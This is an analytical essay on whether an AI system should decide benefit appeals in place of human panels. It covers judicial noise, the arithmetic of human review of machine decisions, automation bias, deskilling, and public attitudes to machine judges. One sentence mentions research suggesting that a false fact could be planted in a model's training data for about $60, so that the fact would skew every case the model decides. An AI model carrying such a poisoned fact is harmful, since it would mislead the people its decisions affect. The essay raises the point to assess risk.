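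The judges' 2,000 months are also a net figure, made up of about 3,150 months too many for some people minus about 1,150 months too few for others. Leniency toward the second group does not help the first. If only wrongful prison time counts, the judges' lead shrinks to 3,150 months against 4,000.

If two judges sentenced each defendant separately and the court took the average, the bias would stay at two months, but the noise would fall because one judge's scatter would partly cancel the other's. The score would be 2² + 5²/2 = 16.5, slightly better than the machine's, but the court would need twice as many judges. The machine's operators could do better still by taking four months off every sentence, which would bring its score down to 1. But to know that its bias was four months, they would need to know the right sentences.

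Real courts are inconsistent enough for this to matter. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in and around Houston, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

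Some of this could be good judgment that the data don't capture. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for rulings that no simple rule could explain and checked a sample of them against the hearing records. Each sampled ruling had an explanation, such as a mistake in the data, charges in another county, or something particular about the case. But missing details like these should affect a magistrate's agreement with herself as much as her agreement with a colleague, so they can't easily explain the drop from 76% to 55%. That drop seems to depend on who was sitting that day.

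The rate of disagreement also gives a minimum error rate, even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. When two people give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. If the Houston cases were as alike as they looked and had a right answer, at least 22% of the rulings were mistakes.

The same check is useless for a machine that never disagrees with itself, because its floor is zero whether it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Comparing consistency therefore reveals people's mistakes but not the machine's. A mistake shared across cases is also more dangerous. At a panel discussion that Harvard Law School reported on, one speaker cited research by Google suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. If a court used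 one model for everything, that fact could skew every case it was relevant to.

Language models are not always as steady as Katz and Zamir found. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several models on courtroom scenarios and got noticeably different results from different models, and from the same model on different runs. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good impression influences other judgments, but more prone to judge someone favourably just because she was a victim. Replacing judges with one of these models would therefore reduce some biases and increase others.

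### What this means for the tribunal's 400 errors

The premise that machines decide better is best supported where there are many similar cases, everyone agrees what counts as a mistake, and mistakes eventually come to light. The tribunal's appeals meet these conditions to different degrees. Suppose that 4,000 depend on recorded facts, such as months of residence, 3,000 on disputed facts, such as whether the claimant can walk 50 metres, and the remaining 3,000 on whether the claimant could "reasonably" work.

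The premise is safe for the first group, where a simple program would be enough. For the second, it is plausible but open. The question about the 50 metres has a true answer, and a later medical examination might reveal it, just as the years after a clear scan reveal whether the scan was right. But a formula can only use what somebody has observed and recorded, and the experiments with language models didn't test whether they could tell if a witness was telling the truth.

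For the third group, where the standard itself is unsettled, the tribunal could show only that the system is more consistent than the panels. That has some value to claimants, whose outcomes would otherwise depend on which panel heard them, but it does not establish that the system's decisions are better, as the better-decision argument requires.

If the gap between 12% and 8% were the same in all three groups, but could be demonstrated only in the first, the tribunal could prove that the panels cause 160 extra errors a year. The other 240 would be an estimate, and 120 of those would depend on a standard that nobody had yet agreed on.

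## Whether a human reviewer improves a machine's decisions

A tribunal that can prove its system's advantage in only some of its appeals can compromise by having the system recommend an answer in every case and an official check it before it goes out. Governments that use algorithms for serious decisions mostly do something like this. The check improves accuracy only if the official corrects more errors than she introduces.

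### When checking adds errors

The tribunal's system gets 800 of its 10,000 appeals wrong. Suppose that reviewers catch 30% of those errors and overturn 3% of the 9,200 correct decisions. They fix 240 errors but create 276, which raises the total to 836, even though they are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. This happens because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to one.

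In general, let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side grows as the system improves, so the same reviewers can help a poor system and harm a good one.

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review (c = 30%, f = 3%) | How many times likelier reviewers must be to overturn a wrong decision |
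|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,640 | 4 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,104 | 7.3 |
| 8% | 800 | 836 | 11.5 |
| 4% | 400 | 568 | 24 |
| 1% | 100 | 367 | 99 |

These reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct when the system errs in one case in eleven. If the tribunal buys a better system and keeps the same review procedure, it may lose much of the improvement.

A tribunal won't usually know c or f, but it can instead check whether more than half of the reversals are right. If they are, review reduces errors. Here only 240 of the 516 reversals (47%) are right.

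The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the system refuses 5,000 claimants and pays 5,000, with 400 mistakes in each group, and that a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does three. Reviewers who check only the refusals will reverse 120 wrongful ones and 138 correct ones. Errors rise by 18, but the reviewers remove 360 units of harm and add 138. If they check only the payments, they remove 120 units and add 414. The tribunal should therefore have people check its refusals but not its payments.

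In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) builds a similar rule into software for distributing humanitarian aid. The software can queue households for a person to consider, but it can't reject anyone. Nowak has so far trained it only on an invented population, which doesn't show how well people would work through such a queue.

### What experiments have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task, both separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

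Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The first figure is relevant to an institution that is not allowed to let a machine decide by itself, because it is choosing whether to give its staff the tool. The tribunal is deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that could work without one, so the second figure is more relevant.

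That second comparison is a little harsh. It uses whichever performer scored better, which sometimes depends partly on luck, whereas an institution has to choose before it sees the scores.

The result depended on whether the people or the system performed better to begin with, which is a more serious problem for the tribunal. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the system, but it did worse than the system alone, by 0.54, when the system was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast clearly because it used the same procedure, and a system with the same accuracy, on different tasks.

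| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer over the machine's. If so, a tribunal's reviewers are least likely to help when it adopts a system because the system outperforms the panels.

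The type of task mattered too. The combinations lost 0.27 against the better performer when people had to choose between fixed options, as a reviewer does, but gained 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Combinations may do better at creative work because people can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the machine. An official might therefore write a better letter with the system's help but still be bad at checking its decisions.

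Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models, and found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because the rest did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

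AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check more, but they call their own checks a sanity test. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably out of date.

Both analyses suggest dividing a task between the person and the machine instead of having the person repeat the machine's work. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task in advance. In the larger update, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The division of labour may not have caused the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. But the result fits the Swedish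 breast-screening trial, in which software sorted the scans and radiologists read them. At the tribunal, an official could find out how far the claimant can walk, and the system could apply the rule.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the machine didn't alert her. For example, the system doesn't flag that a doctor's letter is missing, and she doesn't look for it. In a commission error, she follows the machine despite evidence against it. For example, she signs a recommended refusal even though the doctor's letter in the file contradicts it.

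*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects evidence that experts make these mistakes too, even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't reliably help, since in some experiments they made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues is more favourable to explanations, but it measures improvement over people working alone, which isn't the same as catching the machine's errors.

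The job itself encourages automation bias. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers replace an operator because the machine works better, then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. Judging whether the machine is right can be harder than doing the original task, and it is dull. An official who signs 50 of the tribunal's decisions a day will encounter about four wrong ones. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, she would encounter one every two days and would have little reason to expect an error in any given file.

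Reviewers also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden risk tools' recommendations to release defendants, and so jailed more people than they would have by following the tools. Some judges have also been harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. An override isn't necessarily an error, because a judge may care about something the score leaves out, a point made in the research on bail in New York. That possibility is a poor defence of overrides that vary with the defendant's race.

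Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can improve a machine's decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of suspected child neglect or abuse, and staff decide which to investigate. Green acknowledges a study in which the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account. If so, they were more like the person who knows about the professor's broken leg than a reviewer who rereads the file the machine has already read.

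### Cover for the system and blame for the reviewer

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. He argues that these policies fail to catch errors and also do harm by making people feel safe about systems that nobody should be using.

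His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court knew of complaints about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court. Susienka adds that COMPAS was never meant to decide cases by itself but has often done so in practice.

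Green's dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A judge could use a score to settle close cases, yet the sentence in the case under appeal might have been the same without it. Green's practical advice doesn't depend on the dilemma. He says officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it unless people frequently overrule it. He would also require an agency to produce evidence that its reviewers help, and to win public approval, before it adopts the system.

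A reviewer can also take blame that would otherwise fall on the people who chose the system, becoming the kind of "moral crumple zone" that Karen Yeung warned about. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers.

Green describes one such case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

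The detective was partly to blame, since he could have looked for other evidence. An operator can be partly at fault and still serve as a moral crumple zone if he takes more of the blame than his control over the outcome justifies. If the tribunal disciplined its hurried official for missing a wrongful refusal, it could tell the claimant that it had dealt with the problem without changing the software or giving the official more than eight minutes a file.

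### Whether working with AI wears away skill

Reviewers need skill to catch mistakes, and people may lose a skill they stop using. In an American survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians were worried about this. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others, so researchers could see how the doctors performed without it after getting used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and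 in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have made a large difference. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they couldn't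 adjust for unrecorded differences such as inspection time.

Budzyń and colleagues also found that in the later period, doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. Most trials have found that such software raises detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors working without the software had already lost some skill. A change in the patients would explain the low rates, both with and without the software, more simply than a loss of skill. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

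A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted all polyps of at least 5 mm, not only adenomas. The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after its removal. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but after its removal they did about as well as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

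This trial doesn't settle the matter either. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found instead that trainees who had learned with the software performed better later, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Institutions can reasonably treat skill loss as a risk to monitor, but not as an established effect.

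A similar loss could make the tribunal's review harmful. Suppose its reviewers start out catching 40% of the 800 errors and overturning 3% of the correct decisions. They fix 320 errors and create 276, which leaves 756. If the system and the rules stay the same but the share of errors they catch falls by a fifth, roughly as much as the Polish doctors' detection rate fell, they fix 256 and leave 820, more than there would be without review.

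The next generation of reviewers may be a bigger problem, because they might never have decided an appeal from the beginning. The Polish doctors had learned their skill over decades without AI, and the tribunal's first reviewers would have learned theirs on the panels.

### What real review requires

Time is the easiest requirement to quantify. One official who spends eight minutes on each file can sign all 10,000 decisions in a year. If each file gets the 42 minutes a panel would spend on it, the tribunal needs five officials. That is still a third of the 15 people who sit on the panels, so real review saves less money than the phrase "human in the loop" may suggest.

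More time won't help much if the reviewer has only the file that the system has already processed. Suppose she studies each file carefully, errs in 12% of cases, as the panels do, and always follows her own view. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will correct 704 of its 800 errors and overturn 1,104 of its correct decisions. The tribunal ends up with 1,200 errors, the same number as if the panels had decided every case.

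Her view is still useful if the tribunal treats a disagreement as a reason to look again. She and the system disagree in 1,808 cases, and only 96 of the other 8,192 decisions are wrong. Suppose the tribunal holds a hearing for each disagreement, where someone can question the claimant and ask for missing documents. These cases are difficult, but even if 30% of the hearings end in the wrong decision, they add 542 errors, for a total of 638 instead of 800. The hearings reduce errors as long as fewer than 39% of them end in the wrong decision. They would cost about £720,000 at the panels' rate of £400 each, on top of the reviewers' pay.

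For this to work, the reviewer has to decide before she sees the system's answer. Green reports that asking people to make a preliminary decision can improve how they use a machine's advice. The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that people and the system make unrelated mistakes. If a badly translated letter misleads both, they will agree on the wrong answer and the case won't get a hearing.

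The reviewer also needs practical authority to overrule the system, not just formal permission. If she has to write a page and get a manager's signature whenever she overrules it, but can agree without explanation, she has a reason to agree even when she has doubts. The tribunal could ask for a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees. It would also have to protect her from punishment for a reasonable reversal that turned out badly.

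A quota of reversals would be a mistake, because the number of reversals alone shows very little about whether reviewers reduce errors. The reviewers in the first example reversed 516 decisions and increased the number of errors, while reviewers who reversed 516 decisions and were right every time would have left only 284 errors. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the machine as a rubber stamp, but if the machine is right 92% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 92% of cases.

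The tribunal therefore needs records of which decisions its reviewers reversed and why, and independent auditors to check whether the reversals were right. The auditors should also check some decisions that the reviewers let stand, since records of reversals don't show the errors that reviewers missed. Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch, which measures how many the screeners notice and gives them a reason to stay alert. The tribunal could do the same by planting files with a known mistake among the real ones, as long as it removed them before any letter went out.

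### What a signature cannot supply

A reviewer who signs off on every decision corrects none of the system's 800 errors and adds the cost of her salary. She doesn't improve the decisions, so that can't be the reason to employ her. Most of the other arguments for a human role don't support employing her either, because they depend on the reviewer doing more than signing off.

Susienka wants an official to endorse a grave decision as his own, but a reviewer who doesn't read the files can't endorse a judgment she hasn't considered. Pasquale wants one person to hear another and respond to her arguments, which this reviewer never does. The reviewer also gains none of the skill that MacIntyre's followers value in a practice. If judging requires consciousness, having a conscious person present while the machine decides isn't enough. The reviewer doesn't protect citizens from a corrupt minister either,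 because she won't notice that every appeal from one region has failed.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require role-reversibility of whoever judges. The reviewer doesn't judge, so she doesn't meet this requirement even though she could one day claim a benefit and have the same system decide her case. Green mentions the phrase "skeuomorphic humanity", from another article that Brennan-Marquez co-wrote, for arrangements in which a person seems to be deciding but nobody is. A skeuomorph is a design feature kept only for show, such as the shutter sound on a phone's camera.

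A reviewer's signature can give a claimant someone to complain to, but that person is far from answerable if they can't explain the decision or change the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that researchers studying human control mostly ask whether the professional judged well with the machine's help. Ji thinks they should also ask whether the person affected can question the decision and help to reshape it. A claimant can't do either when the official they reach is following a script.

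An official's signature on a refusal they haven't read may satisfy the wording of a law against fully automated decisions, but even its legal value is uncertain. The official in Joseph Pintarich's case had not read the letter either, and a court that followed the majority there might conclude that the official who signed the refusal had not decided the appeal.

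## What people want from those who decide about them

If claimants accept a decision more readily when a person has signed it, an official who signs refusals without reading them might still be worth employing. Avery (2025) tested a similar idea in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*. He had people read about a court interpreting a statute on the use of a public park. In one version the court relied only on its own deliberation, in another it used AI for research, and in a third it merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and written. The text of the ruling was identical in all three.

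He measured whether people felt the ruling had moral authority, whether it could influence their own moral views, and whether they saw it as a sign of what others believed. All three measures fell when AI wrote the opinion, even though the court had approved it. They fell less when AI did only the research. A parallel experiment with statutes had similar results.

A judge belongs to the community, so her ruling is some evidence of what its members think. It may be reasonable to infer less about their views from a machine's ruling, but it is harder to explain why the same words should have less moral authority when they come from a machine.

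In his later essay on artificial legal intelligence, Avery considers the objection that courts already use AI without any measurable loss of public trust. He answers that courts are at an early stage of using it and that the public doesn't see much of this use. If he is right, a court that discloses how it uses AI will lose authority that a more secretive court keeps.

### Being heard by a machine

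People's reactions to a decision also depend on how they were treated. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Their opinion of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the process was fair than on whether the outcome favored them. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

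Someone who loses a case accepts the result more easily if she could give her side, the judge took it seriously, and officials treated her with respect. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice. Speaking gives her a chance to change the result and also shows her that she counts. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a process was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when the experimenter had already made the decision and wouldn't change it.

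Farooqui concludes in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") that even an accurate AI judge would do badly on procedural justice, because it can't really listen or empathise. He gives no data of his own on AI judges, but Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had already tested much of this claim in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2021).

Their first experiment, in September 2020, involved 1,710 American adults. Each read one story about a man called John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. Respondents then rated how fair the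 procedure was, from 1 to 7.

The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the person. A hearing added 0.30 points and an understandable decision added 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found much the same, with a gap of 0.58 points and gains of 0.29 and 0.30. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, which is real but not enormous. The average ratings in the second experiment were:

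| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The two gains together are about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that gave John a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human judge who gave him neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could help a machine replace an official who decides from documents alone and can't explain how. It is less useful to the tribunal, whose panels already hear claimants. If the panels' decisions are as easy to follow as the system's, the system would still start about half a point behind.

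Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a hearing is worth less before a machine. But in the table, a hearing adds 0.36 points for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, and in the first experiment it added 0.47 and 0.13. Either difference could be due to chance. Combining the two experiments, with more weight on the larger one, suggests that a hearing adds about 0.17 points less before a machine, a difference right on the usual borderline for ruling out chance. So Farooqui may be right that people value a machine's hearing less, but they still value it.

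Susienka would expect people to object more to machines when more is at stake. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, the order she would predict. But these differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of the stakes.

The researchers also looked at which beliefs accompanied the lower ratings for algorithms. Doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. If this analysis is right, people mainly want a human because they expect a better decision. However, people who already dislike machine judges may rate them as less accurate for that reason, and the researchers acknowledge they can't verify the analysis's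 assumptions.

### Minds and success rates

In an older set of experiments, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray give more weight to what people think a machine's mind is like. They recruited Americans and Canadians online, about 240 for most of the studies, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make a decision.

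| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

These gaps are much larger than the one Chen and colleagues found. The questions were different, and a person can think a procedure is fair but still believe a machine shouldn't carry it out. Chen and colleagues also told their respondents that the algorithm was very good at the job.

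Bigman and Gray asked participants to rate each decision-maker's ability to think and plan, and its ability to feel. In the parole study, participants rated the machine 2.73 out of 5 for thinking, compared with 3.88 for a human committee, and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.70. Both differences helped explain why people found the machine less acceptable. Participants apparently shared, in part, Davis's belief that only a being with experiences can make moral judgments.

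But making the machine seem to have feelings didn't clearly make it more acceptable. When it spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings also made people uneasy. In the successful surgery, the machine's perceived lack of thought helped explain the gap, but its perceived lack of feeling did not.

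Greater ability might also make a machine more frightening. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a common finding that people fear those they see as competent but cold, and gives killer robots as an example. But Bigman and Gray found that only 7% of participants chose a machine over a doctor when both made good surgery decisions 75% of the time, while 72% chose the machine when its rate was 95%.

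That change depended on seeing the two rates side by side. When separate groups each rated only a doctor or only a machine, the machine scored lower, and a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no clear difference, even though everyone had read that doctors averaged 75%. A tribunal that tells claimants only that its system errs in 8% of cases may therefore persuade few of them. It should also publish the panels' 12% error rate, though the gap between the two rates is much smaller than in the surgery experiment.

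In another study, 100 people could choose who should decide about the surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the machine. This is awkward for institutions, because the most popular arrangement often does worse than the machine alone when the machine performs better than the human.

### What a story about John leaves out

The people in these experiments had nothing at stake. Bigman and Gray paid most of their participants 20 or 30 cents. Nobody had to wait nine months for a human. Nobody in the experiments by Chen and colleagues spoke to an algorithm; they only read that John had, and that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions during the hearing. A real claimant might find talking to an algorithm absurd, or might be relieved to tell it something she would be ashamed to tell a panel.

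Both sets of experiments are also older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Many people have since had long conversations with chatbots, which could make a hearing before a machine seem more natural, but people have also seen these systems invent facts. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the United States.

Real cases involve people with something at stake, but it is harder to tell what they are objecting to. In 2020, after England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, its exam regulator set grades using a formula based partly on each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. Students had good reason to object to being judged partly by earlier pupils' results at their school. But the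 teachers' grades were also higher, so the protests don't show whether students would have accepted a more generous formula.

Baseball offers a clearer comparison, because the players who preferred challenges over full automation had experienced both umpires and machines. But a player who loses a close call gets another chance within minutes, unlike a claimant who loses her home.

### How much a preference should count

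Even if better surveys found that most claimants want a human panel, the tribunal would still have to decide how much weight to give that wish.

Claimants who dislike being judged by a machine may have sensed a real wrong, the lack of recognition that Susienka describes. Moral philosophers often treat a widespread intuition as evidence. Most people know, for example, that it would be wrong to convict an innocent man to calm a mob, even if they can't explain why.

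An intuition is weaker evidence when it rests on a factual mistake. If a claimant rejects the system only because she thinks it makes more errors than a panel, she has no objection to machine judgment as such. People's objections would be stronger evidence if they persisted after people had seen and believed the system's record, and when their own cases were at stake. In the surgery experiment, 28% chose the doctor over a machine with a much better record. They may have cared about something besides success, or they may not have believed the figures.

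Even a persistent objection can be wrong. Most Americans disapproved of interracial marriage when the US Supreme Court struck down bans on it in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967. Their disapproval had lasted for generations, but it wasn't evidence that these marriages wronged anybody. It therefore matters whether people's objections depend on something morally important. If claimants objected less once a named official had to answer for the system's mistakes, that would suggest they had been worried about accountability. If they objected just as much to a machine that counted months of residence as to one that assigned blame, it would be harder to credit them with moral insight.

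The preference might also matter even if it is mistaken, because institutions depend on people's cooperation. Chen and colleagues suggest that public views about fairness may themselves be a reason to keep human judges, although other reasons could outweigh them. They also cite research linking perceived fairness with obedience to the law. For the tribunal, the more immediate danger is that people who distrust the system won't appeal at all.

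Whether this danger outweighs the system's greater accuracy depends on how many people stay away. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claimants do so because a machine will decide, and half of them were entitled to the benefit. The system then makes 760 errors in the remaining 9,500 cases, and 250 people lose money they should have had. The total is 1,010 wrong outcomes, still fewer than the panels' 1,200. The panels would do better on this count only if more than about 950 people stayed away. The tribunal could estimate the number by introducing the system in some regions before others and comparing how many people appeal. The system might also attract claimants, because it takes a day and many people can't wait nine months.

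Anyone who argues from consent also has to ask how the tribunal obtained it, because a claimant has not consented if the tribunal fooled her into thinking its process was fair. The students who spoke after the experimenter had decided still thought the process fairer, so a tribunal could make refusals more acceptable with hearings that changed nothing. Chen and colleagues warn about this and about soothing but untrue explanations. They mention the worry that people may have "false consciousness", believing a process is fair when it isn't.

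Institutions also shouldn't satisfy every preference that would make people more willing to accept their decisions. If many litigants would accept rulings only from men, a court should still appoint women. Preferring a human to a machine doesn't insult a group of citizens, as preferring male judges does, but it can harm other claimants if the tribunal keeps less accurate human panels for everyone. This is a reason to let each claimant choose, as Vos proposes.

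Finally, the preference may be a prejudice that people will outgrow. Huq suspects it is little more than taste, and Woods thinks people judge machines by an unfair standard. Avery's experiment seems to support them, since people rated a ruling lower even though its text had not changed. But who wrote something can legitimately affect its authority. A stranger's order to pay £500 isn't binding, even if it is worded exactly like a court's. The preference is therefore a prejudice only if a human author adds nothing to a ruling's authority, which is the question in dispute.

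If the preference for human decision-makers is a prejudice, it should fade as people use machines and find that their cases turn out well. But fading wouldn't prove it was a prejudice, because people also get used to bad treatment, and someone who has never met a human panel may not know what she is missing. The most useful evidence would come from claimants who had experienced both and could choose freely between them the next time.

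The tribunal could start with a simpler test. It could tell 1,000 randomly chosen claimants the error rate and the wait for a panel and for the system, then let them choose between the two. It could offer another 1,000 the same choice with equal waits, to separate the wish for a person from the wish for a quick answer. If most of the second group chose the system, the tribunal could no longer say that it kept panels for everyone because claimants wanted them. If most chose the panel, and showed that they had understood the error rates, the tribunal would have good reason to keep offering one, even if nobody could yet say whether those claimants were right.

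## Where institutions keep a human, and how they can justify it

Legislatures, rather than the people affected, have mostly chosen who must take part in such decisions. Their rules, along with private and experimental schemes, differ mainly in what they require a person to do.

| Rule or scheme | What a person has to do |
|---|---|
| Canada's federal directive, for high-impact decisions | Make the final decision |
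| California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing | Take part in the decision |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Be able to oversee the system and override it |
| An American arbitration service | Review the machine's draft and issue the award |
| EU and UK data protection law, where a machine may decide alone | Usually, look again if the person affected asks |
| Utah's trial of prescription renewals | Check the first 250 in each class of drug, then take doubtful cases |

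### Where a person has to decide

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about any automated decision system they plan to use. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on how much its decisions could affect people's rights, health or income, and how hard the effects would be to undo. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

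This is close to Susienka's view that people should make the decisions with the highest stakes, and it has the same drawback. A department couldn't let a system make a high-impact decision even if the system had proved more accurate at it than the department's officials.

In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. The governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before. The ban gives workers limited protection, because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager can simply agree with the software. A human decision protects a worker much better if the manager has to explain it.

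Some lawyers argue that the right to a fair trial already requires a human judge. Article 6 of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Farooqui quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, who says this right "requires access to a human judge". The body that represents Europe's bar associations wants a guarantee of a human judge at every stage of a case. But no European court has yet had to rule on an AI judge.

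Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, reaches a similar conclusion but rejects one of the usual arguments for it, that an AI judge can't be independent because its designers and data determine its rulings. Górski replies that education, background and prejudice "program" human judges too. Independence means that nobody puts improper pressure on the court, and engineers could in principle protect an AI system from a minister's pressure, as the law protects a judge.

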